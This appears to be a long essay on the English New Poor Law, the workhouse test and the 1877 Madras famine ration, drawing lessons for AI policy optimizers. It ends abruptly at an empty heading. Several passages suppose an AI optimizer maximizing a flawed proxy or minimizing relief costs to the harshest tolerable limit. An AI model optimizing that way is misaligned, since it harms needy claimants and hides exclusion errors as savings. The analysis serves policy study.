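# Historical Failures of Calculated Welfare Administration and What They Warn About AI Policy Optimization

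## Welfare by calculation, and what an AI policy optimizer would do

Calculated welfare administration is the use of a formula, test, ration or quota to decide who gets public help, how much they get and what they must do for it. Governments have done this since at least the nineteenth century. England's workhouse test of 1834 offered relief only inside a workhouse, so accepting the offer counted as proof of need. Later administrations set famine rations by weight, gave districts quotas for grain and sterilizations, and calculated benefit debts by computer. Some of these schemes seriously harmed the people they were supposed to help.

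An AI policy optimizer is an AI system that searches for the rule, tax or allocation that scores best on a stated measure of social outcomes. Researchers have built such systems to design taxes in simulated economies, and welfare agencies already run simpler predictive software on real claimants. A scheme run by a language model that proposes tax rates has the same parts as one run by a relief commissioner with a ledger.

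### The five parts

Every calculated welfare scheme has an objective, which is the quantity its designers want to raise or lower, such as the number of people in poverty or the cost of relief. It also has a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something officials care about but cannot observe. Officials or software apply a rule that turns the proxy into a decision about a person or a place. Finally, the scheme has a channel, good or bad, through which reports of harm reach someone with the power to change the other parts.

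A common modern example is the proxy means test, which at least fifty low- and middle-income countries use, according to *On the Meta-Design of Allocation Problems* (2026). Governments in these countries rarely know what a household earns. They predict its consumption from things a visitor can record, such as housing quality, education and assets (Yamin, 2025, *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information*). The objective is to relieve as much poverty as a fixed budget allows, the proxy is predicted consumption, and the usual rule sends money to the households with the lowest predictions. The channel, if there is one, might be an appeals desk.

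The proxy used to estimate poverty and the rule used to allocate money can fail separately. Yamin simulated cash transfers with household surveys from nine African countries. The standard rule treats every prediction as exact, so it concentrates money on the households that look poorest, including some that look that way only because the prediction is wrong. Yamin's alternative rule adjusts each estimate for its uncertainty before dividing the budget. With the same predictions and budget, it reached about 1.8 times as many poor people as the standard rule. It also achieved 24.5% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of consumption, compared with 14.6% for the standard rule. Using a more flexible machine-learning predictor with the standard rule achieved 20.7%, so improving the prediction helped, but less than improving the rule.

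An AI policy optimizer can be separated into parts in the same way. *LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) simulates an economy of up to a hundred workers, each a language model with a written biography and a skill level drawn from US census data. The workers choose how many hours to work, and another language model, the planner, proposes income tax rates.

The planner's objective is a social welfare score, the sum of u/z over all workers. Here u is a worker's utility (a number for how well off the worker is) and z is the worker's income before tax. Dividing by income gives poorer workers more weight. A one-point gain in utility for someone earning $20,000 counts five times as much as the same gain for someone earning $100,000.

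Utility is the proxy. In the basic version it comes from a textbook formula:

u = (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1−η) − ψ·h^δ

In this formula, c is income after tax and h is hours of work. The constant η sets how quickly extra income loses its value, while ψ and δ set how much work counts against a worker's welfare. A second version subtracts a fixed penalty whenever the language model classifies a worker with that biography as dissatisfied with the tax.

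The rule is a schedule of seven tax brackets, and the planner can change the rates by up to 20 percentage points at a time. The simulation collects the tax and returns it in equal shares. The workers then adjust their hours, and the planner receives a summary of incomes and utilities, recent welfare scores and the best schedules so far. In one variant the workers also vote each year on whether to keep the planner. Without the vote, the feedback consists only of quantities that the designers chose in advance. A worker's decision to cut hours shows up in the planner's feedback, but workers cannot report that the utility formula is wrong or that the tax has done damage that the formula omits.

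In a different design, *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) scores its tax planner on both productivity and equality, and the planner cannot observe how skilled its citizens are.

Software already in use on real claimants usually does only part of what a policy optimizer would do. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) was testing a model to select claims for review, with staff making every decision. A month earlier, the department had said in a written answer, published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation. On this account, staff judge claims that the model has selected using a proxy for error. How well this protects claimants depends on how often staff disagree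 with the model, which neither source reports.

### Inclusion and exclusion errors

Any rule that sorts claimants will sort some of them wrongly. Refusing help to someone who is entitled to it or needs it is an exclusion error, and giving help to someone who is not entitled to it or does not need it is an inclusion error.

Suppose 1,000 people claim a benefit and 100 of them are ineligible. The agency runs a check that flags 10% of eligible claimants and 80% of ineligible ones. It flags 90 eligible people and 80 ineligible people, so more than half of the 170 people flagged are eligible. If the agency stops payment to everyone flagged, it wrongly cuts off 90 people (exclusion errors) and keeps paying the 20 ineligible claimants it missed (inclusion errors). If it only opens a review, the 90 face a needless investigation, and some may still lose their benefit because they cannot find a document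 in time.

An official could correctly describe this check as wrong for 10% of eligible claimants or for 53% of the people it flags. The second figure depends heavily on how rare ineligibility is. If only 20 of the 1,000 claimants were ineligible, the same check would flag 98 eligible people and 16 ineligible ones, so 86% of its flags would be false. In the same written answer to Parliament, the UK government put benefit fraud at 2.2%, although that figure leaves out honest mistakes.

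Something similar happened with a DWP algorithm for housing benefit. In the pilot, two out of three "high risk" cases were receiving the wrong amount, according to *DWP algorithm mistakenly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024) by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch. But over three years of real use, two-thirds of the flagged claims were legitimate, according to The Guardian's *DWP algorithm wrongly flags 200,000 people for possible fraud and error* (2024). Big Brother Watch estimated that the unnecessary checks cost about £4.4m.

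Agencies can trade one error for the other by moving the threshold, the score above which the software flags a claim. The table continues the example with made-up figures for a higher and a lower threshold. Each of the last four columns totals the harm under a different judgment of how bad the two errors are, and the lowest total in a column marks the best threshold under that judgment.

| Threshold | Eligible people flagged | Ineligible people missed | Errors equally bad | A miss is 3 times as bad | A miss is 15 times as bad | A false flag is 5 times as bad |
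|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 100 | 100 | 300 | 1,500 | **100** |
| High | 18 | 60 | **78** | 198 | 918 | 150 |
| Middle (the check above) | 90 | 20 | 110 | **150** | 390 | 470 |
| Low | 270 | 5 | 275 | 285 | **345** | 1,355 |

Every column uses the same software and the same claimants. Only the weights differ, and this changes the best policy from flagging 365 people to flagging none.

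*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) derives the general formula. Let a be how bad it is to flag an eligible person and b how bad it is to miss an ineligible one, with correct decisions counted as zero. The agency should then flag a claimant when the probability of ineligibility is at least a/(a + b). If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a false flag is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 80%, and if a miss is four times as bad, it falls to 20%. Elkan also points out that standard learning methods aim for accuracy, which amounts to using 50%. An agency that uses these methods without discussing how bad each error is therefore treats them as equally bad.

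Data cannot determine how much weight to give exclusion error (missing people who are poor) relative to inclusion error (selecting people who are not). *Predicting Poverty* (2025) holds that exclusion error clearly matters more if the aim is to reduce poverty, but that inclusion error also matters when budgets are tight, as they usually are. The *Methodological Note on Targeting Errors Measurement* (2025) from the World Food Programme, the UN's food aid agency, sets no universal limit. It gives 5–20% as the typical range for both errors in the design of the agency's programs and tells its offices never to accept 50% or more. Basic proxy means tests do far worse than the typical range. Yamin cites a 2018 study of nine African countries in which they missed about 72% of the poor on average, while about 37% of the people they selected were not poor. Such error rates are one reason to ask whether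 to target at all. *Two errors of targeting* (Cornia and Stewart, 1993) weighed both errors across existing programs and concluded that universal benefits did better than precise targeting in most cases.

### Goodhart's law

The discussion so far has assumed that claimants do not change their behavior in response to being measured. Goodhart's law is the observation that a proxy tends to lose its link to what it stands for once people or machines are pushed to improve it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy in 1975. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his statement that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it".

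*The Trouble with the View from Above*, a 2010 essay for Cato Unbound by the political scientist James Scott, describes a simple case, France's tax on doors and windows. An assessor could get a good estimate of a house's size by counting its openings from outside. Peasants responded by building and renovating houses with as few openings as possible. The treasury made up its losses by raising the tax per opening, but Scott writes that the damage to residents' health lasted more than a century.

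Goodhart's law describes a tendency, and whether it holds in a given case depends on the proxy. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats a proxy as the true goal plus an error and examines the effect of selecting for ever more extreme scores. If extreme values of the goal are more common than extreme errors, a very high score still mostly indicates a good outcome, and selecting harder continues to improve results. As extreme errors become more common, selecting harder first stops helping and then does harm. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that a past correlation between proxy and goal is not enough, and that designers need to test the proxy under the pressure they intend to put on it.

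This matters for AI because software can try far more rules than any committee. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within a formal model, that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true goal. It also proves that an agent with sufficiently limited capabilities can improve on present conditions using an imperfect proxy. If the model is a fair guide, a crude measure that did little harm when a clerk applied it could become dangerous when a strong optimizer maximizes it.

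A proxy can also be poor before anyone optimizes for it. In 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a model to predict which children were likely to suffer abuse or neglect. The county had too few deaths and near-deaths to train on, so the designers used placement in foster care within two years as a stand-in for harm. As the political scientist Virginia Eubanks argues in Scientific American's *Algorithms Designed to Fight Poverty Can Actually Make It Worse* (2018), the model therefore predicts a decision by the agency and the courts, not maltreatment itself.

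### Legibility, and the line from ledgers to software

Officials can't apply a rule until they can see whom it covers. Legibility is Scott's word for arranging people and land so that a central authority can count and direct them. Permanent surnames, numbered roads and land registers are examples. His main illustration in the Cato Unbound essay is German forestry, which from the eighteenth century treated a forest as a yearly yield of timber. Foresters' tables left out everything else people took from the woods, such as fodder, thatch, nuts and medicines. The foresters then replanted the forest to match the tables, with trees of one species and one age in straight rows. Yields held up for nearly a century before the soil was exhausted.

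Scott argues that state officials who remake a society to fit their own simplified picture of it destroy things they never measured and turn out to need. He accepts that some legibility is unavoidable, for example in delivering disability benefits. He says the worst disasters also required great confidence in scientific planning, an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist. *a review of seeing like a state in six tweets* objects that the authoritarian state is the real culprit, as an arsonist is in a wildfire. If so, the record is weaker evidence against calculation than Scott believed, and a democracy would have less to fear from using an AI optimizer.

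Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018) connects this history to present software most directly. It calls automated eligibility systems and predictive models a "digital poorhouse" because, like the county poorhouse, they deter poor people from seeking help, and they investigate and punish those who do. In King's College London's *The Poor Laws 2.0*, Andrew Guise similarly compares the 1834 Poor Law with Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit.

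In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade describe machine learning as a successor to bureaucracy, since both put people into categories and act on the result. The new categories are finer and adjust automatically, but people often do not know which ones they are in, which makes it hard to object. Farrell's *High Modernism made our world* (2024) leaves open whether language models might capture some of the local, practical knowledge that older planners threw away.

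### Questions for each case

We can compare schemes as different as a famine ration and a fraud-detection model by asking four questions. The first is what the scheme optimized, which may differ from its announced purpose. In 2006 the governor of Indiana promised the state's neediest people a better chance to escape welfare, and signed a $1.16 billion contract with a group of companies including IBM to automate eligibility decisions. He also promised $500 million in administrative savings and another $500 million from finding fraud and ineligibility.

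Eubanks reports in Scientific American that Indiana's new system could not distinguish an honest mistake from attempted fraud, and that a forgotten signature could count against an applicant. The state issued a million denials in three years, 54% more than in the three years before.

It also matters who could object and whether anyone had to listen. Angry citizens, legislators of both parties and overburdened local governments pressured Indiana's governor. In South Africa, a think tank and a civil society movement went to court over the automated vetting of a relief grant, and the High Court found the system unconstitutional. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley recounts the case in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026).

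The time it takes to correct a system matters because people go on losing money or food while a dispute runs. Indiana canceled its contract in 2009, about three years after signing it. South Africa launched its grant in May 2020, and in August 2026 the government's appeal had still not been heard.

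## The English New Poor Law of 1834

English parishes were calculating welfare payments before 1834. According to the economic historian George Boyer, the Elizabethan poor law of 1601 required parish overseers to put the able-bodied to work, apprentice poor children and give money to people who could not work. The occupiers of land and houses in each parish paid for this through a local tax called the poor rate. By the early nineteenth century, many rural parishes were also topping up the wages of employed men, using written scales to set the amount.

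### How the relief scales worked

*Welfare Reform, 1834* (Clark and Page, 2008) describes the scale used in Todenham, Gloucestershire, in 1832–33. The parish put a family's weekly need at 1s. 3d. for each member, plus 2s. 6d. for the husband and wife together. (A shilling, or 1s., was 12 pence, or 12d., and a laborer typically earned about 10s. a week.) A couple with four children therefore needed 7s. 6d. plus 2s. 6d., or 10s. If the husband earned 8s., the parish paid the other 2s.

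Other districts measured need in bread. *Poor Law Commissioners' Report of 1834* reprints several of these scales. In 1821, magistrates meeting at Cambridge's Shire Hall set a single man's weekly income at the price of four quartern loaves, each weighing a little over four pounds, and that of a couple with three children at the price of eleven. Relief therefore rose automatically when the price of bread rose. The magistrates also told overseers to add something for sickness and for families whose good behavior deserved encouragement.

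Under this kind of top-up, a man loses a shilling of relief for every extra shilling he earns until his wage reaches the family's line. In the Todenham example, a father of four who raised his wage from 8s. to 9s. would still end the week with 10s. How many men this affected depended on the parish. In Stradbroke, Suffolk, a family with three children was entitled to 12s. 3d. when farm wages were 8s. In Ash, near Sandwich in Kent, the line was 9s. and the wage 14s. 3d., so an employed man got no relief. Clark and Page found that the line for a family with three young children equaled or exceeded the ordinary farm wage in 81 of 261 rural parishes.

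Wage top-ups were often a small part of poor relief spending. In Todenham, eight laborers with large families received 14s. 8d. of the 79s. paid out, less than a fifth. Most of the rest went to widows and infirm old men. But in Ardleigh, Essex, at least 22% of men aged 15 to 59 received unemployment payments at some point in 1821.

If a parish refused relief, the applicant could also complain to a local magistrate, who could set an amount and order the parish to pay it. Ardleigh's account book for 1795 records a payment of 5s. to John Lilly "on complaint by order".

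### The case against the scales

In 1832, after farm laborers rioted across southern England, the government set up a royal commission on the poor laws. The economist Nassau Senior and the reformer Edwin Chadwick helped prepare its 1834 Report, which condemned the scales.

The commissioners' main argument was about incentives. In Senior's Report they asked what motive a man had to be skilled, honest or diligent if he received 10s. every Saturday because his family had five members. They held that wage top-ups made laborers idle and hostile, that farmers paid low wages knowing the parish would make up the difference, and that the resulting poor rates could ruin a district. Their worst case was Cholesbury in Buckinghamshire, where the rates rose from £99 in 1816 to the equivalent of £367 a year in 1832. Landlords then gave up their rents, farmers gave up their tenancies, and the parish could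 collect no more. The commissioners feared that the decline would feed itself, since each abandoned farm left more people unemployed and fewer farms to tax. They acknowledged finding no other parish in this state.

They could also compare parishes. Local respondents in strict parishes tended to describe the laborers as no worse than before, or better, while those in parishes that used scales called them degenerate. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because scales were most common in the grain-growing southeast, where farms needed many hands at harvest and few in winter. A shortage of winter work could have caused both the generous relief and the laborers' discontent.

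The commissioners had gathered the evidence in a hurry, through unpaid investigators and a questionnaire of up to 53 questions. They judged perhaps half of the returned questionnaires worthless but printed them all. They had an outline of the Report ready in early 1833, soon after most of the investigators' findings began to arrive. In Senior's Report they defended the result by arguing that the errors of many thousands of witnesses tend to cancel out. That holds for independent errors but not for a prejudice that most of the witnesses share, and many of the witnesses were farmers, clergymen and landowners who drew their income from the same land on which the rates were charged.

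### Less eligibility and the workhouse test

The commissioners wanted to keep relief but confine it to what they called indigence, the state of someone who cannot work or cannot get a living by working. They defined poverty as the state of anyone who has to work for a bare living, and they thought the public should not relieve it.

The commissioners' rule for separating paupers from independent laborers is known as less eligibility. The Peel Web's *Principles of a sound system of Poor Relief* reprints the rule, which required that the pauper's situation "on the whole shall not be made really or apparently as eligible" (desirable) as that of "the independent labourer of the lowest class". The commissioners reasoned that if paupers lived better than the worst-paid laborers, laborers would give up work and become paupers.

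The rule makes the living standard of the poorest worker the benchmark for relief. On the same page, the commissioners complained that the people who distributed relief knew very little about how such workers lived. They also reported that workhouse food was almost always better than what laborers ate at home. Cutting food until the workhouse was worse than a cottage would have meant feeding people less than an already meager diet. The reformers mostly planned to make the workhouse unpleasant in other ways. Clark and Page describe the intended regime as wholesome but monotonous and confining.

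The workhouse test applied the principle of less eligibility. In the passage reproduced by The Victorian Web, the commissioners recommended ending nearly all relief to able-bodied people and their families outside "well-regulated workhouses", with an exception for medical care. An official would offer the workhouse and infer from the answer whether the applicant was desperate or had some other way to live, without having to ask what he earned, how many children he had or whether he had looked for work.

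A test that claimants apply to themselves needs much less judgment from the people running it, which suited reformers who distrusted parish officers. Some witnesses had wanted Parliament to prescribe every detail of relief, but the commissioners doubted that the existing officers would carry out detailed rules any better than general ones, according to another extract on The Victorian Web.

The Poor Law Amendment Act of 1834 grouped parishes into unions, each with a workhouse, and created a central Poor Law Commission to supervise them. Each union's Board of Guardians, made up of local magistrates and elected members, took over decisions about relief. Large landowners and occupiers, who paid the most for relief, had extra votes in those elections and therefore the most say over who received it.

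### When a work test saves money

Screening by hardship means attaching an unpleasant condition to aid so that only people in real need will claim it. Economists call the condition an ordeal. British officials in India later used the same reasoning in famine relief, and it is part of the case for work requirements in American aid programs today.

In *Workfare versus Welfare*, Besley and Coate (1992) worked out when such a test costs less than paying people without one. In their model, the government wants to bring everyone up to a minimum income at the lowest cost. It knows how many people are poor but not which ones. It can require claimants to do public work, which Besley and Coate assume produces nothing of value. The requirement separates poorer people from better-paid people because it takes time away from paid work, so better-paid people lose more income by claiming.

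Suppose subsistence is 10s. a week. Needy workers can earn 6s. in a six-day week and everyone else can earn 12s., but officials cannot see anyone's earnings. Without a test, the parish has to pay the 4s. top-up to both groups, since anyone can claim to be needy.

A full-time work test deters false claimants, because nobody would give up 12s. in wages to receive 10s. in relief. But needy workers also lose their 6s. in wages, so the parish must pay them 10s. instead of 4s. The test costs the parish an extra 6s. for each needy worker and saves 4s. for each false claimant, so it saves money only if false claimants would otherwise outnumber needy workers by more than 1.5 to 1.

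A part-time test does better. Suppose the parish requires four days of work and pays 8s. A needy worker earns 2s. in the other two days and reaches 10s. A better-paid worker would lose 8s. in wages to gain 8s. in relief, so has no reason to claim. This is the cheapest test that works, and it breaks even at a ratio of 1 to 1. The table shows the weekly cost of each policy for 100 needy people.

| People with adequate wages who would claim a top-up | Top-up for everyone who claims | Four-day test | Full-time test |
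|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 600s. | 800s. | 1,000s. |
| 100 | 800s. | 800s. | 1,000s. |
| 150 | 1,000s. | 800s. | 1,000s. |
| 300 | 1,600s. | 800s. | 1,000s. |

In Besley and Coate's general version, the part-time test is cheaper whenever the low wage is less than the high wage multiplied by the share of potential claimants who are not needy. With the wages of 6 and 12 used here, more than half of the potential claimants must not need help. The workhouse resembled the full-time test, since an inmate could not go out to work for a farmer.

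It was also expensive to run, which the model leaves out. Clark and Page note in the published version of their paper, *Welfare reform, 1834* (2019), that in 1842 each person in a workhouse cost 63% more than each person receiving outdoor relief (help outside the workhouse). The reformers knew that workhouses cost more per head, but they expected to save money because far fewer people would claim relief.

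### Needy people who refuse the test

The calculation above assumes that every needy person accepts the workhouse. If 20 of the 100 dread it so much that they refuse and go hungry, the full-time test costs 800s. instead of 1,000s., and it breaks even with 100 false claimants instead of 150. If 60 refuse, the test costs 400s., the same as top-ups for all 100 needy people with no false claims. If more than 60 refuse, the test costs less than top-ups even when nobody makes a false claim.

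When claims fell, a Board of Guardians saved the same amount whether the missing claimants had found work or were starving, so a board that looked only at its accounts could not tell the difference. The workhouse test reduced inclusion errors (relief given to people who did not need it), but its exclusion errors (people in need who went without relief) also appeared in the accounts as savings.

Besley and Coate's model excludes this outcome by assumption, because it requires the program to lift every poor person to the minimum income. They acknowledge that the real workhouse may have failed this condition, since many writers have argued that for many of the poor the workhouse was worse than receiving nothing.

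Besley and Coate's analysis of deterrence suggests how a careful designer could create relief that needy people refuse. The 1834 reformers wanted to discourage people from becoming poor, as well as to sort those who already were. Besley and Coate show that a light work requirement does not deter poverty, because it only replaces work the poor would have done anyway. If deterrence is worth pursuing, the cheapest design is the harshest one the poor will still accept, which leaves them no better off than with no relief. Any needy person who finds the work even slightly harder than the designer assumed will then refuse it. An AI policy optimizer set to minimize cost would go to the same limit, probably more precisely than the commissioners did.

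The sorting argument also works only if the poor have low wages and can do the work. Some people cannot, and Besley and Coate mention bad backs and certain mental ailments as conditions that officials cannot easily verify. If people are poor because they find work unusually hard to bear, a work test drives away "exactly the wrong group". The model also treats claimants as individuals, although in 1834 a father's refusal determined what his children ate.

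Officials also knew more than they do in the model's basic case. Todenham's overseers subtracted a man's wage from his family's need, so they must have known the wage, but they could not see whether he might have earned more. Besley and Coate treat this case separately and find that the argument for a work test is weaker, because a better-paid worker would have to cut his earnings to pass as poor.

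### Rents and migration after the reform

If relief had done as much damage as the commissioners believed, cutting it should have produced visible gains. Clark and Page looked for these gains in land rents, because landowners ultimately bore much of the poor rate. If relief only transferred money from landowners to the poor, each £1 cut should have raised rents by £1. If it also made laborers idle and discouraged investment, rents should have risen by more.

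The 1834 Act was useful for this purpose because it cut spending much more in some parishes than in others. In parishes that had spent more than £0.60 a head, average spending fell from £1.07 to £0.68. In the others, it fell only from £0.42 to £0.40. Clark and Page compared rents before and after the reform in 2,207 rural parishes. They used each parish's earlier spending to predict its cut, so that local booms, which could both raise rents and reduce claims, would not distort the results.

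Their preferred estimate is that rents rose by only £0.25 for each £1 cut from relief. They infer that much of the relief had subsidized wages, and that farmers had to pay higher wages once it stopped. They also find no sign that relief had kept surplus laborers in the countryside, since deeper cuts did not reduce the population across 6,948 rural parishes.

The rent estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from a fall of about £0.39 to a rise of about £0.89. Before Clark and Page adjusted for county, population density and other differences between parishes, the estimate was £1.04. Their pre-reform rents come from individual plots of land, which are a rough guide to a whole parish. Even so, none of their main estimates points to the large hidden losses the commissioners described.

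The effect of relief on birth rates is less settled. Thomas Malthus and his followers held that paying relief for each child encouraged the poor to have more children. Clark and Page (2008) did not test this, but they report that Boyer found higher fertility. Melander and Miotto (2023), in *Welfare Cuts and Crime*, cite five other studies, published between 1926 and 2020, that concluded Malthus was mistaken.

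### Child deaths and theft

Rents cannot show whether families went hungry. *The new poor law and the health of the population of England* (Green, Mesevage and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the spending cuts raised mortality at ages 1–4 by 8–10% and lowered life expectancy at birth by 2–4% in rural England and Wales. The study used records from over 7,700 rural parishes, historical questionnaires and mortality data, according to King's College London's *New study links 19th Century poor law to rising child mortality* (2025). The researchers identify the loss of family allowances as a key cause of the higher mortality.

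An earlier working-paper version by Green and colleagues reports that a 10% fall in relief spending was associated with a rise of roughly 1.5–2.0% in early childhood deaths. This estimate could mislead if the places with deeper cuts were becoming unhealthier for other reasons. But the pattern fits the policy, since infants and toddlers in large families had the most to lose when parishes stopped basing relief on the number of children.

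Szreter, Mooney and the same two colleagues, joined by the economist Hilary Cooper, give larger numbers in an opinion article, *The tragedy of the repeated history in Britain of austerity causing mortality*. They write that annual mortality under age 10 rose by 12.5% in 307 rural unions, causing 19,000 extra child deaths a year. The 12.5% covers a wider age range than the paper's 8–10%, so the two percentages need not conflict. The death toll is harder to accept, because if 19,000 deaths were a 12.5% increase, about 152,000 children under 10 must have been dying each year beforehand in unions that held about 30% of the population. England and Wales recorded roughly 350,000 deaths a year at all ages around 1840, and 30% of that is 105,000, so the paper's figures are safer to use.

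The mortality results and Clark and Page's suggestion that farmers raised wages to make up for lost relief can both be true. A farmer pays a bachelor and a father of six the same wage, whereas Todenham's relief scale had paid 1s. 3d. a week for each child. If farmers replaced that money with a general rise in wages, total income in the village might hardly change while the largest families lost a great deal.

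Some people made up the loss by stealing. Melander and Miotto used spending and crime records for 52 English and Welsh counties from 1820 to 1842 to compare counties that had spent heavily before the reform with those that had not. Criminal charges followed similar trends in the two groups until 1834, then rose faster in the counties that lost the most relief. Melander and Miotto calculate that the reform led to about 2,700 additional non-violent property crimes a year, such as petty theft and poaching, an increase of 17.2%.

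Two further results make hunger a likely explanation. The effect was about twice as strong from October to April, when farm work was scarce, and there was no effect on thefts by domestic servants, who generally did not receive poor relief. The data count charges, not crimes, so stricter policing could produce the same pattern, but the authors found that changes in county police forces did not explain it.

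### How strictly the unions applied the test

Historians disagree about how much of the 1834 plan the unions carried out. Few able-bodied men were recorded in the early 1840s as receiving unemployment relief outside the workhouse, but a significant number received outside relief on grounds of illness. Clark and Page cite a 1975 study by Anne Digby that treats this as disguised unemployment relief, and a 1985 study by William Apfel and Peter Dunkley that found vigorous enforcement in Bedfordshire.

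The objection affects some conclusions more than others. Spending fell sharply where it had been high, from £0.98 to £0.64 a head in the southeast, compared with a fall from £0.48 to £0.44 in the north. The studies of mortality and crime measure the effects of these cuts, so they don't depend on every union having enforced the test. But we can't tell from them how much of the harm came from the test itself. A family might have lost its allowance and refused the workhouse, or lost its allowance because the guardians were saving money in some other way. No study described here counts the needy people who turned the workhouse down.

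Conditions inside workhouses also varied. *Workhouse labour, less eligibility and the new poor law* (Darwen, 2026) finds that inmates' work in the second half of the nineteenth century differed markedly between regions, and that women and children seldom did hard labor of any kind. This corrects the popular image of universal stone-breaking. The findings are weaker evidence about the first years of the reform, when the spending cuts took place. A workhouse could also deter people by confinement alone.

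### The Andover workhouse

The principle of less eligibility set an upper limit on how well paupers could live but no lower limit. The Poor Law Commission limited food in the same way. It assigned each workhouse a standard diet, which local guardians could reduce but not exceed.

In Andover, Hampshire, the guardians set rations below the commission's diet, and the workhouse master took some of the food or money for himself. Inmates crushed animal bones for fertilizer and were so hungry that they fought over fresh bones and ate the marrow and gristle even from rotten ones. The test was aimed at able-bodied adults, but 66 of Andover's 97 inmates at the 1841 census were children.

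Hugh Munday, one of the guardians, raised the matter with the board in February 1845. His colleagues dismissed it as rumor. He interviewed inmates, who confirmed the story. When the board still refused to ask for an inquiry, he wrote to three members of Parliament. The commission's assistant commissioner for the district that included Andover then investigated. In 1846 a parliamentary committee condemned the guardians' harshness and the commission's irregular conduct, and in 1847 Parliament replaced the commission with a board that included cabinet ministers.

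Correction therefore took about two years from Munday's first complaint, and it depended on a guardian willing to go over his colleagues' heads. Families who stayed out of the workhouse had no equivalent means of correction. Szreter and colleagues write that nobody at the time measured the rise in rural child deaths, and that contemporaries focused instead on the much higher death rates in cities such as Manchester and Liverpool.

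## The one-pound famine ration in Madras, 1877

When the monsoon failed in southern India in 1876, the colonial government offered relief mainly as paid work on roads, canals and reservoirs. By mid-January 1877, more than 1.1 million people were on relief works in Madras Presidency, the British province that covered much of the south. Their pay depended on an estimate of how much grain an adult needs each day. William Digby's *The Famine Campaign in Southern India* (1878) reprints much of the official argument over that estimate. Digby edited a Madras newspaper and had criticized the administration, but he quoted both sides' letters at length.

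### From Bihar to Madras

Three years earlier, Sir Richard Temple had directed famine relief in Bihar, in northern India. The viceroy, Lord Northbrook, planned on one pound of grain a day per person, including children. Temple argued for one and a half, pointing out that Bengal's prisons gave about two pounds of food to inmates who did no work, and that many people on relief would be working hard in bad weather. The Secretary of State for India backed Temple, preferring to give slightly too much.

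The Environment & Society Portal's *Government response* records little or no mortality in Bihar. It adds that many British officials criticized Temple for spending too much, and that he took the criticism seriously.

In January 1877 the Government of India sent Temple south to inspect relief. In its instructions, it asked for "the most severe economy", because relief and lost revenue might cost £6.5 million, and said it could not undertake to save life whatever the cost. That same month it also promised that human life would "be saved at any cost and at any effort", words that Digby printed at the front of his first volume.

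### How the wage worked

Madras was paying male laborers two annas a day, enough to buy about a pound and a half of grain with some money left over. On January 19 Temple proposed a wage based on one pound of grain. He called it "a matter of opinion" whether a pound could sustain life, and suggested watching the laborers for a week or two to see whether their physical condition worsened. According to Digby, Temple hoped to cut spending by a quarter. Medical officers in Madras objected, but the provincial government adopted the proposal on January 31.

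Under the new scale, a man who did half the standard public works task, or about half a cubic yard of digging a day, received the price of a pound of grain plus half an anna. He received a whole anna instead of half if he did three-quarters of the task.

Temple said that the lower wage could still buy a pound and a half, because the half anna would buy another half pound. That was true where a rupee bought at least 16 pounds. In one town a rupee bought only 13 pounds of rice, so a wage of one and a half annas bought about 1.2 pounds and left nothing for salt, vegetables or firewood. Some districts paid a little less than one and a half annas, and gang foremen took a customary cut.

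The low wage was also meant to test need. Temple's instructions cited relief works in northern India that had drawn more than 200,000 people a day in 1873–74. Officials there cut wages to subsistence, insisted on a full day's labor and threatened to stop people going home at night. The crowds left, and an official report concluded that hardly anyone had needed help. Without explaining what happened to the people who left, the instructions recommended strict labor tests, large works that might be far from home, and cooked food for most people who could not work.

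Temple also argued that a pound of grain a day must be enough on relief, because poor villagers could hardly get more in ordinary years. The principle of less eligibility in England used the same benchmark.

### Cornish's objection

In February 1877 W. R. Cornish, the sanitary commissioner of Madras and the province's adviser on public health, protested that a pound was too little. District medical officers had reported in an 1863 inquiry that a healthy working man ate at least a pound and a half of grain a day, and often much more. Cornish had published a study of southern Indian food and prison diets in 1864, which Hall-Matthews's *Inaccurate Conceptions* (2008) cites in its account of his dispute with Temple.

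Cornish also calculated the nitrogen in the ration, as a measure of its protein. According to the physiology he relied on, a man used up 9 to 12 grams of nitrogen a day at rest and about 19 in ordinary labor. A pound of rice contained about 5 grams. Cornish thought severe labor required at least 13 grams, and that half an anna could not buy enough pulses, fish or milk to make up the difference.

He also had evidence from prisons. Madras improved its prison diets in 1867, and annual deaths fell from 107 per 1,000 prisoners to about 22 over the next eight years. Other improvements might explain part of that fall. But when one prison superintendent punished men with half rations until they finished their work, sickness and deaths rose, and deaths gradually fell again after the punishment stopped.

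Temple replied that soldiers stayed healthy on rations with less nitrogen than Cornish demanded. Cornish answered that Indian soldiers abroad bought extra food with their pay. In 1872, a detachment of 184 men with no market nearby tried to live on its rations, and 17 died. Temple's figure for British soldiers at sea came from a hygiene manual that had miscopied the weekly bread ration as four ounces instead of four pounds.

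Surgeon-Major Townsend, the Government of India's sanitary commissioner, made a better point for Temple's side when he noted that later research had weakened the theory that physical work uses up muscle tissue. He was right, since muscles get their energy mainly from carbohydrate and fat, and Cornish had therefore explained the danger partly wrongly. But the ration was still too small, because a pound of rice supplies only about 1,600 kilocalories, too few for a day of digging.

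The mistake was in the estimate of how much food a person needs. An AI policy optimizer given one pound as the minimum might find cheaper ways to deliver it, but could not detect that the minimum was wrong without measurements of the people living on it.

### Sundays and children

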